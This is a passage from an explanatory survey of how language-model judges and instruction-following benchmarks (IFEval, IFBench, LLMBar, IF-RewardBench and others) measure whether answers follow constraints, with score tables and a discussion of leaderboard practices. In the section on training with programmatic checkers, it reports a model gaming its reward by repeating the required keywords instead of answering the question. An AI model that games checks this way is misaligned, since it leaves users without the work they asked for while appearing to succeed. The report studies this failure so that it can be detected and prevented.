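These weights come from visitors' votes, not from an experiment that varied style alone. Explaining each step of a reasoning problem can make an answer both longer and more accurate, and the regression may then attribute some of the effect of accuracy to length. LMSYS planned randomised trials to separate the effects of length and accuracy.

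Tone also matters. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to label the tone of each answer, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Correcting for tone in those cases would penalise the model for doing what the visitor asked.

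Research reviewed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that rich formatting and fake references sway both human and model judges.

### Preference for the judge's own outputs

A judge may also favour its own answers. Dubois and colleagues checked for this by running AlpacaEval with three judges. Each row of the table gives one judge's win rates, in percent, for four models against GPT-4 Turbo.

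| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

Mistral Large gave itself 12.8 points more than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it also gave the other three models between 4 and 10 points more. Claude 3 Opus is a clearer case of self-preference, because it scored itself higher than GPT-4 Turbo did and scored the other models lower. People didn't judge the same pairs, so we can't tell whether Claude overrated its own answers or GPT-4 Turbo underrated them. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, so the preference was smaller than most of the differences between models.

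### Polished answers that don't follow the instruction

Regression can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure. It cannot show whether the judge noticed that an answer did the wrong thing. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds no correlation between model judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers, to test whether judges notice which answer in each pair follows the instruction and which doesn't. A hundred of the pairs come from existing collections of human preferences, edited so that one answer is objectively better. In the other 319, the wrong answer usually looks more impressive.

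The largest group of misleading pairs starts from two related instructions. The right answer is a weak model's response to the first instruction, and the wrong answer is a good response to the second, usually from a stronger source. For the landlord letter, the wrong answer might be an excellent letter about a leaking roof. Zeng and colleagues then removed any pair that most of their ChatGPT judges got right and checked the rest by hand.

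With a plain prompt, GPT-4 judged 93.5% of the ordinary pairs correctly but only 73.1% of the misleading ones, where guessing would give 50%. ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 did about as well as guessing on the misleading pairs, although the filtering put ChatGPT at a disadvantage.

Telling GPT-4 to prioritise following the instruction faithfully raised its accuracy on these pairs to 80.8%. Accuracy reached 82.8% when GPT-4 also wrote its own answer and a list of criteria for the instruction before judging. Asking it to reason before its verdict was less helpful, at 76.6%, because it often reasoned in favour of the more polished answer.

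For comparison, two human experts judging the same pair of answers agreed on 95% of the misleading pairs and 90% of the ordinary ones. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and come from only 80 pairs. Still, they show that careful readers who know what to look for can usually tell which answer follows the instruction.

Newer judges have closed much of the gap. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of 88.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 88.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on LLMBar's misleading pairs. But each LLMBar pair has one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't, while judges often have to compare answers that each meet some constraints and break others.

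### Which constraints judges misjudge

IF-RewardBench tests this harder task with 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests and 202 come from longer conversations. The other 247 include a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user types anything. An instruction has 5.4 constraints on average, of seven kinds:

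- Numerical constraints set quantities, such as a 15-line poem.
- Format constraints set the layout, such as a bulleted list.
- Content constraints require or forbid a topic or word.
- Linguistic constraints concern language and grammar, such as writing the first paragraph in German.
- Style constraints set the genre, tone or point of view.
- Situation constraints give the model a role or setting, such as Churchill near the end of the Second World War.
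- Action constraints require a particular operation or behaviour, such as outlining a plot or refusing questions about religion.

Instructions can combine constraints in different ways. A "single" instruction has one constraint, and an "and" instruction has several that apply at once. A "chain" lists tasks to do in order, such as giving the year of the *Mona Lisa*, then its background, then its influence. In a "selection", the task depends on a condition, such as describing a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't.

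Wen and colleagues tried to keep other influences out of their comparisons. The same model wrote all the responses to an instruction, so their style was similar. Programs checked the constraints that could be checked automatically, and two annotators judged the rest. One response counted as better only if it met every constraint that the other met and at least one more. The better response was longer in 49.35% of pairs, so preferring longer responses would not help a judge.

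In the main test, the judge gets a checklist of the constraints and marks which ones each response meets. The researchers then rank the responses by the share marked as met. In another test, the judge compares whole responses in pairs, without the checklist.

In the table, F1 combines the share of the judge's findings that were correct with the share of cases it found, and 1 is perfect. The ranking scores are Kendall correlations, where 1 means every pair is in the right order and 0 means no relation to the right order.

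| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints broken | Ranking with checklist | Ranking without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
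| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |

The first column is the least informative. The responses met 74.6% of their constraints, so a judge that approved everything would score about 0.85 there, roughly the same as Llama 3.3. The second column shows the main weakness, which is failing to notice broken constraints. People also missed some, but fewer.

A high score on LLMBar didn't guarantee a high score on IF-RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-V2, a small model trained to score responses, was right on 88.1% of LLMBar's misleading pairs, level with DeepSeek-V3.2, but its ranking score on IF-RewardBench was 0.133.

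Model judges were most accurate on numerical and format constraints and least accurate on situation and style, where they also fell furthest behind people. If a request asks for a polite letter of under 120 words, a model judge is therefore more likely to misjudge the politeness than the length. Model judges were also less accurate on chains and selections than on single constraints or simple combinations.

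The most striking errors involved conflicts between a system prompt and a user. In one example, the system prompt required a single sentence in double quotation marks, but the user asked for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The benchmark treats the system prompt as binding, but GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 both chose the response that followed the user's request. On a group of instructions with frequent conflicts like this, GLM-4.6 had a ranking score of −0.568, which means it tended to rank responses in the reverse of the correct order. GLM-4.6 identified the conflict in the example, and its stated reason for its choice was that the latest request should take priority. Because the error was in which rule it applied, a clearer prompt for the judge might fix it.

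Reasoning helped on this benchmark, unlike on LLMBar. GLM-4.6's ranking score with the checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284 when its thinking mode was off. Taking the majority of five separate judgements raised the score to 0.484.

Large differences between judges had a modest effect in practice. When Wen and colleagues used judges with checklists to pick the best of eight responses to new instructions, the responses picked by Gemini 3 Flash met 85.1% of the constraints, while those picked by Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the weakest judges, met 80.7%.

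### Unequal access to a leaderboard

Even unbiased votes can give a misleading ranking if some developers can choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Google had ten private models on the site in the first three months of that year. Developers could see how each version scored and publish only the best.

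Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because some score higher by chance. To show this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

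LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlap, so their difference is ordinary noise, but a developer who publishes the higher score still benefits from that noise. The more important disagreement is about how large the gain is. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. LMArena replies that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions to vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

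The paper also finds unequal access to data. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. LMArena objects that open models make up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. Much of this dispute is over which models count as open, since the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone and 38.6% with open-weight models included.

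Such data can be valuable for training. When the researchers raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that Arena-Hard uses a model judge and fixed prompts, so the result doesn't show an equal gain in human votes. But Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, so some gain in human votes is likely.

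The site has since changed some of its rules. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promises a public list of retired models from June 2025, after the paper found that 205 of 243 models had disappeared from comparisons and only 47 were officially retired. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers can still test several private versions and withdraw them, which the paper had recommended banning. If a model was tested privately before release, its score now stays preliminary until the model receives enough new votes.

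Collecting new votes corrects a score that was high by chance, but a developer that has learned what voters like keeps its advantage. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. That entry later dropped in the rankings when Arena corrected for tone, emojis and formatting.

### Which biases remain in 2026

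Correction works best for biases related to answer order and length. Showing each pair in both orders balances out a position preference, and adding a length term removes most of the advantage that long answers have in an overall score. The judges still have these biases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges of answers about images as well as text, finds that many change their verdicts when the order changes and that length affects them even more.

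Judges differ in their length bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked answers down for added filler and rewarded more complete ones, while the other three judges favoured length regardless of content. A length correction estimated for one judge could therefore make another's scores worse.

A judge's preference for its own outputs is harder to remove. *MM-JudgeBias* still finds it, whereas *Judging the Judges* finds that judges don't always favour models from their own family. Using several judges makes a score less dependent on any one of them. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averaged the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. Switching from one judge to another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points but barely affected the ranking.

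None of these corrections helps when a judge fails to notice a broken constraint. Averaging several judges' scores doesn't help either if all the judges miss it, which is most likely for constraints on style and role. An evaluator can avoid the problem for word limits and required phrases by checking them with a program.

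## How does a program check whether an instruction was followed?

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in November 2023, uses no judge. The model under test answers 541 prompts, and a short program checks each constraint in them. The constraints come in 25 types, which fall into nine groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word three times |
| Language | 1 | Respond only in Korean |
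| Length | 4 | Use at most 120 words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Give exactly four bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request, then answer it |
| Letter case | 3 | Use capital letters only |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Most instruction types have blanks to fill in. The word-count type, for instance, can set a maximum of 120 words or a minimum of 400. Each prompt therefore comes with a set of values for the program to use, such as "at most" and 120. The model receives only the prompt and has to get the values from its wording.

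The quickest way to make such prompts would be to take a base prompt such as "write an essay" and add constraints at random. Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with this. Some constraints conflict, such as a request for five paragraphs and a limit of fewer than 20 words. And if every word limit used the same phrase, a high score might show only that the model could handle that phrase. They therefore worked in four steps:

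1. They generated base prompts and added one to three randomly chosen constraints to the end of each.
2. They gave a language model a few examples of illogical prompts, used it to find others, and removed them.
3. They used a language model again to reword the remaining prompts.
4. They checked and edited every prompt by hand.

One finished prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink. The answer must include the name, location and year as numbered items, in fewer than 487 words. The sample response is 11 words long, so the limit tests very little. A 12-word limit would be much harder to meet but would count as the same type of constraint and carry the same weight in the score.

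### Three checkers

Simplified versions of three checkers look like this:

```
under_word_limit(response, limit):
    words = split response at spaces and line breaks
    return (number of words) < limit

ends_with(response, phrase):
    remove any blank space from the end of response
    return (response ends with phrase)

has_no_commas(response):
    return (response does not contain ",")
```

Each function returns true or false. None of them takes the request as an input, so they cannot detect the non-answers that Yoon and colleagues warn about.

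For the landlord letter, the limit is 120 and the phrase is "Kind regards". The first two functions give these results:

| Letter | Under 120 words | Ends with "Kind regards" |
|---|---|---|
| 118 words, ending "Kind regards" | Pass | Pass |
| 131 words, ending "Kind regards" | Fail | Pass |
| 118 words, with "Kind regards" in bold | Pass | Fail |
| 118 words, with the tenant's name below "Kind regards" | Pass | Fail |

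The third and fourth letters fail for the reasons given earlier: the bold-text asterisks and the signature. IFEval avoids arguments about signatures by stating in the constraint that no other words should follow the phrase. The tenant's prompt doesn't say that, so this checker is stricter than the tenant's request.

Whether the letter meets the word limit also depends on how the program counts words, which the tenant didn't specify. A program that splits text only at spaces counts "follow-up" as one word, while a program that also splits at hyphens counts it as two. This difference can change the result for a letter close to the limit.

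### Strict and loose accuracy

Strict accuracy uses the response exactly as the model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues found that this fails some responses that a person would accept, like the letter with the bold ending. They therefore added a loose measure, which also tries the check on edited versions of the response. There are three possible edits:

- remove the asterisks that mark bold or italic text
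- remove the first line, in case it is an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- remove the last line, in case it is a remark such as "Hope it helps."

The program applies these edits singly, in pairs and all together, which gives seven edited versions. With the original, that makes eight. The response meets the constraint loosely if any of the eight passes:

followed loosely = followed(version 1) or followed(version 2) or … or followed(version 8)

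Suppose the model writes "Here is a draft letter:" on its own line, followed by a letter of 118 words. The response has 123 words, so it fails the limit under the strict measure. Removing the first line leaves 118, so it passes under the loose measure. If the model also adds the line "Hope it helps." at the end, the total is 126, and the program has to remove both lines to get below 120. The loose measure also accepts the letter with the bold ending and the one with a signature, as long as the name is on its own line.

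But the loose measure can also accept letters that are too long. Suppose a 123-word letter has "Dear Ms Khan" as its first line and "Kind regards" as its last. Removing both lines takes away five words, which brings the letter within the word limit. The original version passes the check on the ending. The letter therefore passes both constraints loosely, although no single version meets both. Zhou and colleagues recognise that removing lines can let an overlong response through, and they recommend the loose measure only as a complement to the strict one.

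### Accuracy by prompt and by constraint

An evaluator can measure accuracy by prompt or by constraint. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the responses meet.

With strict and loose versions of each, IFEval has four scores. These were the first results, in percent:

| Score | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
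|---|---|---|
| Prompts, strict | 76.89 | 43.07 |
| Prompts, loose | 79.30 | 46.95 |
| Constraints, strict | 83.57 | 55.76 |
| Constraints, loose | 85.37 | 59.11 |

PaLM 2 S was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and Zhou and colleagues caution that the difference in size makes it hard to compare directly with GPT-4. Under the strict measure, GPT-4 met every constraint in 416 of the 541 prompts and PaLM 2 S in 233. The loose measure added only 13 prompts for GPT-4 and 21 for PaLM 2 S, so bold text and introductory lines explain few of their failures.

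Prompt-level accuracy falls quickly as prompts get more constraints. If a model meets each constraint with probability 0.8357, GPT-4's strict rate, and its successes are independent, then:

- it meets two constraints together with probability 0.8357² ≈ 0.70
- it meets three together with probability 0.8357³ ≈ 0.58

GPT-4's actual figure of 76.89% is higher than either, mainly because many prompts have only one constraint. Failures can also occur together. A response that is too long may break both a word limit and a sentence limit, which counts as two failed constraints but only one failed prompt.

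The choice of score can change the reported result as much as a new version of the model can. GPT-4's lowest and highest scores differ by 8.5 points, so comparing results from two papers means little unless both report the same type of score.

### Scores since 2023

Later models have closed most of the gap between GPT-4's 2023 result and a perfect score. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on a corrected version of IFEval. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the prompts. The best five of the 20 proprietary models were within 2.6 points of one another, and the best open model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 92.1%. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compiled similar scores for newer models, with 94.0% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 and 87.5% for MiniMax M2.5.

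At this level, IFEval is of little use for ranking the strongest models. GPT-5 passed 519 prompts (95.9%) and the second-best model passed 517 (95.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce, as a later section on sampling error explains. Models can also score high because they have trained on these particular constraint types, which is why IFBench, covered in the next section, uses new ones.

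Weaker models still score well below 100% on IFEval. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, scored 58.0% in the tests by Dong and colleagues. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) compares a modified transformer with the standard design, and every model in it scored between 34% and 37% on strict prompt-level accuracy, lower than PaLM 2 S scored in 2023. IFEval could therefore still show progress in small or experimental models, although it showed almost no difference between these two designs.

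Some types of constraint also remain much harder than others. Dong and colleagues broke down the results of six strong models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the IFEval prompts and close variants. The models added a title correctly 99% of the time, but used a given letter the right number of times in only 74% of cases. GPT-5 got the letter count right in 97% of cases, while the other five ranged from 62% to 76%. Models process text as tokens, which often contain several letters, rather than one letter at a time. Dong and colleagues suspect that tokens also cause errors with capital letters and word counts.

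### Composed constraints

IFEval's constraints are mostly separate items on a list. In Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COLLIE*, which came out a few months before IFEval, the constraints are instead formulas that researchers can build from smaller parts. There are two basic parts. One counts units of text, such as characters in a word or sentences in a paragraph. The other requires a particular unit to be at a particular position. Researchers join these parts with "and" or "or". One formula, slightly simplified, is:

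count(sentence, words) = 10 and word 3 = "soft" and word 7 = "beach" and word 10 = "math"

Negative positions count from the end, so position −1 is the last word, sentence or paragraph. The constraints on the landlord letter would become:

count(letter, words) < 120 and paragraph −1 = "Kind regards"

One program turns each formula into an ordinary written instruction, and another checks the response against the formula. Because the instruction and the check both come from the formula, they are less likely to be mismatched.

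Yao and colleagues take the values for each formula from existing text in Wikipedia, news articles and Project Gutenberg's books, because random values could easily produce a formula that no natural sentence satisfies. For example, if the text contains a sentence of 82 characters, the program can generate an instruction to write a sentence of that length, since at least one exists.

The resulting dataset has 2,080 items built on 13 formulas. GPT-4 satisfied 50.9% of them on average in 2023. It always succeeded when asked to begin a sentence with a given word, but only 40% to 60% of the time when asked to end one with a given word. Ending is probably harder because a model writes from left to right, so it has to steer the whole sentence towards the last word. Ending the landlord letter with "Kind regards" is easier because that phrase can follow almost anything.

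### Several turns

People often add conditions as a conversation goes on. The tenant might first ask for a letter of under 120 words, then for a mention of the boiler, then for a version without commas. In *Multi-IF*, He, Jin and colleagues (2024) test this by extending IFEval's prompts to three turns. For each new turn, they pick a constraint type at random and have Llama 3.1 405B write a suitable user message. They then use the same model to look for conflicts with earlier turns, such as a request for a short summary followed by one for at least 800 words, and people check the results. Including translations into seven other languages, the dataset has 4,501 conversations.

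All 14 models did worse with each turn. The average accuracy of o1-preview, a reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 87.7% on the first turn to 78.3% on the second and 70.7% on the third.

This fall is partly arithmetic, because the reported figure averages IFEval's four scores, and two of them require the model to have met every constraint in the conversation so far. Those two would fall even if the model handled each constraint as well as before, just as 0.8357 becomes 0.58 with three constraints. But He and colleagues found that models increasingly broke constraints they had met in earlier turns. In the tenant's case, the model might remove the commas as asked but let the letter grow past 120 words.

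### Other languages

Translating IFEval's prompts doesn't produce a full test of another language, because some constraints make no sense there and others exist only there. Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *M-IFEval*, wrote new prompts in Spanish, French and Japanese, with a native speaker in charge of each. For Japanese, they dropped the word limit and the constraints on capital letters, since Japanese has no upper and lower case. They also added constraints specific to each language:

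- In Spanish, the model might have to use the letter "ñ" exactly five times or punctuate questions correctly.
- In French, it might have to avoid all accents or address the reader informally.
- In Japanese, it might have to avoid katakana, a script used largely for foreign words.

The models ranked differently in the other languages than in English. GPT-4o scored highest of the eight models in English, at 88.6%, but o1 scored highest in Spanish and French, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in Japanese, at 77.0%.

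The ten constraints with the lowest scores were all specific to one language. On average, the models avoided katakana as instructed 14.3% of the time, and they never used "ñ" the required number of times. These results cover only a few models from 2024, with a handful of prompts per constraint. Still, they are consistent with the difficulty models have counting letters in English, and Dussolle and colleagues also suggest looking at tokens as a possible cause.

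### Where checkers still err

A surprising score in another language can come from the checker instead of the model. The word-limit function above splits a response at spaces, but written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so the function would count a whole paragraph as one word. Almost any letter would then pass a 120-word maximum and fail a 100-word minimum.

*MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, therefore uses separate checkers for Chinese and English. The Chinese checker counts characters and treats a run of digits as a single unit. Each constraint is also labelled with the languages it suits, so the construction program doesn't ask for capital letters in Chinese.

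Xiao and colleagues filter out prompts that no response could pass by having a model answer each prompt and keeping only those where the answer passes every check. This removes prompts with contradictory constraints, but also those that are possible and too hard for that model. COLLIE avoids this side effect by using existing text, which shows that a solution exists without a model having to find one.

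Even IFEval's manual review missed some faulty prompts. Dong and colleagues list 49 that they corrected, about 9% of the benchmark. In 29 of these, the prompt asked for all capital or all lowercase letters, while the checker also expected English, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Other errors were more serious:

- One prompt asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker required it fewer than six times.
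- One asked for at least four hashtags, but the checker could count only the letters a to z and not the symbol "#".
- One asked for a joke entirely in Swahili that included the words "thursday" and "amalgamation".
- One told the model to repeat the request word for word and to use no commas, but the request itself contained commas.

Five of the listed prompts contradicted their checkers' settings, and six had constraints that no response could meet all at once. A model that followed every prompt as closely as possible would therefore fail about 11 of the original 541 prompts and get a strict score of about 98%. A score of 94% on the original prompts is thus about four points below the practical maximum.

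A response can pass the impossible prompt about commas under the loose measure. If the model repeats the request on its first line and then writes a story without commas, the original response passes the repetition check, and the version without its first line passes the comma check.

Comparing a checker's verdicts with people's can reveal errors like these. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which tests models on up to 20 constraints in one prompt, audited 19 checkers this way after repairing one that had mistaken a line of formatting code for a title. People labelled the responses without seeing the program's verdicts, and 18 of the checkers agreed with them on every response. The other, which looked for at least two named sources, wrongly failed 3 of 15 responses. A simple program is more likely to make mistakes when recognising named sources than when counting words, because the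 task depends more on meaning.

The audit used only 15 to 31 responses for each checker. A checker that is wrong about one response in 20 would show no errors in a sample of 15 almost half the time.

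## Do scores on checkable constraints carry over to new constraints and wordings?

Developers often generate training examples from IFEval's 25 public constraint types, so a model may score well on these but fail to follow other constraints that users set. Its score can therefore overstate how well it follows instructions, even if the checker makes no errors.

### Constraints kept out of training

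Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues tested for this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* with IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint. Some came from people who described constraints they had tried on language models, and the researchers wrote others to cover particular skills. They kept only those that a Python program could easily check. The types fall into seven categories:

- count, such as mentioning a minimum number of different people
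- ratio, such as writing two statements for every question
- words, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet
- sentence, such as making each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last
- format, such as writing each word on a new line
- copy, such as reproducing a given span of words from the prompt
- custom, which covers complete tasks such as listing the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order

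Except in the custom tasks, the researchers added these constraints to WildChat prompts that had never appeared in the public dataset. People checked that each constraint suited its prompt. The benchmark has 300 prompts, with at most two constraints each.

In the single-turn form, the model gets the request and its constraints together. In the multi-turn form, the conversation already contains a request and a response, and the user asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. For instance, a tenant who already has the landlord letter might ask for a version in which no two neighbouring words start with the same letter.

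Like the tests on unseen tasks, IFBench uses a held-out split, but it holds out constraint types instead of tasks. For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote a separate set of 29 types called IFTrain. As with tasks, how much the two sets differ matters. Both include a constraint, worded almost identically, that requires a keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Both also require palindromes, one in IFTrain and ten in IFBench. Training on IFTrain therefore covers a little of the test.

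### Scores in 2025 and 2026

When IFBench came out in 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on it, while some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

The gap has since narrowed. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scores 95.0% on IFEval and 76.5% on IFBench, according to LLM Stats' *IFBench* and its IFEval leaderboard, which the site last updated in June 2026. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed at 82.9%, a difference of about one prompt in 300.

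Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its overall index of model intelligence on 16 June because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models well enough. But it still separates some strong models. In Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report from the same month, Microsoft's model scored 69% on IFBench and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50%, although the two were comparable on most of the report's other general benchmarks. Microsoft used a taxonomy of constraints for its instruction-following data, so practice with similar constraints may explain part of the difference.

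### Using the checkers as a training signal

A program that can test a response can also reward it. This is the idea behind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Pyatkin and colleagues applied it to constraints in four steps:

1. Take an instruction from a public tuning dataset and add constraints from IFEval and IFTrain, avoiding combinations that contradict each other.
2. Have the model write 16 responses.
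3. Run the checkers on each response and add up the rewards.
4. Adjust the model so that the responses with the higher rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Slightly simplified, the reward for a response to a prompt with n constraints is:

reward = w_1 × v_1 + w_2 × v_2 + … + w_n × v_n

Here v_i is 1 if the response meets constraint i and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i is the weight of that constraint. With equal weights, the reward depends only on how many constraints the response meets.

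Adding up the rewards can hide which constraint a response broke. A landlord letter that meets the word limit but has the wrong ending gets the same total as one that has the right ending but exceeds the limit. Rewarding only perfect responses avoids this ambiguity, but a weak model may then get almost no reward to learn from. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, avoid both problems by rewriting the instruction. If a letter breaks only the word limit, they delete the limit from the prompt and use the letter as a successful response to the revised prompt. They take part of their training data from IFTrain.

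Pyatkin and colleagues started from a version of Tülu 3 8B that had already had instruction tuning and preference training. The table shows its percentage scores before and after training with the checkers. The four columns on the right are for four of IFBench's categories.

| | IFEval | IFBench | Count | Format | Words | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 45.3 | 35.2 | 7.0 | 13.3 |
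| After | 92.2 | 44.6 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 48.1 | 36.7 |

The training clearly helped with constraints the model hadn't practised. The IFBench score rose by 19.1 points, compared with 11.1 for IFEval, but it had far more room to rise. Training removed 59% of the original failures on IFEval and 26% on IFBench.

A comparison of reinforcement learning with DPO, which teaches a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other, also shows that much of a training gain can be specific to familiar constraints. The researchers used the same prompts and checkers for both methods. Each DPO pair had one response that met every constraint and one that broke at least one. With the same Tülu model as the starting point, reinforcement learning reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7%. On IFBench they reached 30.6% and 29.3%, so reinforcement learning's ten-point advantage on familiar constraints shrank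 to about one point on new ones.

A model can also learn to satisfy the checkers and neglect the request. One prompt was a question about what price would maximize a flower shop's profit, with requirements for length, keywords and highlighted sections. The trained model just repeated the five required words over and over. To discourage this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, which scores the general quality of a response. A response that met some constraints gained a point if its quality score was above a threshold and lost half a point if it wasn't.

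This version scored 86.1% on IFEval but only 30% on IFBench, 4.5 points above the starting model, compared with the original gain of 19 points. Its training was probably shorter, at 1,100 steps, which may explain part of the difference, but some of the original gain may have depended on giving constraints priority over the request. Training on the checkers alone also lowered the model's AlpacaEval win rate.

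### What carries over from training

To find out what makes practice transfer, Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training constraints in several ways.

In an experiment that varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six, models trained with a maximum of five or six did better than those trained with a maximum of three. IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two, so training on harder prompts than the tests contain apparently helped.

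Every training run used all 29 IFTrain constraint types, plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest when all 25 were included. The IFBench score depended much less on the number of IFEval types, as one would expect if practising a type mainly improves performance on that type.

**Range of values.** In one condition, the N in constraints such as "at most N sentences" was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. The model scored consistently lower on IFEval than when it was trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range, and often better. The test was the same in every case, so harder questions can't explain the lower scores. Part of what the model learned was specific to the values in its training data.

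**Omitted categories.** Leaving length or keyword constraints out of training lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out letter case or detectable format barely changed the score, which stayed at about 89.7%. Before this training, the Tülu model already met 83% of the case constraints and 94% of the format ones, but only 69% of the length ones, so it had less room to improve on case and format. The letter case result therefore doesn't necessarily show that skill transfers from other constraints.

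Scores also depended on the form of the conversation. After single-turn training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% on IFBench's single-turn form and 71.7% on the multi-turn form, perhaps because editing a finished text to meet one constraint is easier than writing a new text under constraints. Training on a mixture of both forms raised the scores to 54.8% and 72.9%.

### Slightly different prompts

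Models can struggle with new constraint types, but they may also fail on a familiar one when the prompt changes slightly. Dong and colleagues first tested this with Qwen3-8B by changing only the word limits in 48 IFEval prompts. Even changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail.

They then had a language model write nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts, three of each kind:

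- Rephrasing changes the wording but keeps the request and constraints.
- Distractor addition adds a compatible constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs, that the checker ignores.
- Reconfiguration changes the constraint's values, or sets a different task that leads to the same constraint.

Another model, given the checkers' code, screened the variants. In a trial, it caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately faulty prompts. The resulting benchmark, IFEval++, has 5,410 prompts, including the originals, in groups of ten.

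Its main measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 groups in which the model passes all ten prompts.

| Model | Original prompt (%) | All ten prompts (%) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 71.0 | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 27.9 | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 61.8% |

Much of the drop follows from the all-or-nothing rule. If GPT-5 passed each prompt independently with probability 0.959, it would pass all ten only 0.959^10 ≈ 66% of the time. The actual figure is higher because a model that passes one prompt in a group is likely to pass the others. Reliable@10 shows how often a user could change a prompt slightly and get a failure, which an ordinary accuracy score doesn't measure, but it doesn't show that the variants are harder on average.

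Rewording alone lowered scores the least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrased versions in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% for reconfigured prompts and 86.5% for prompts with distractors. Reconfiguration can also make a constraint much stricter, as in one example where "at least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words".

Some models also rank differently on reliable@10 than on the original prompts. Gemma 3 27B, for example, rose from 17th to 7th among the 26 open models.

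### Instructions that go against training habits

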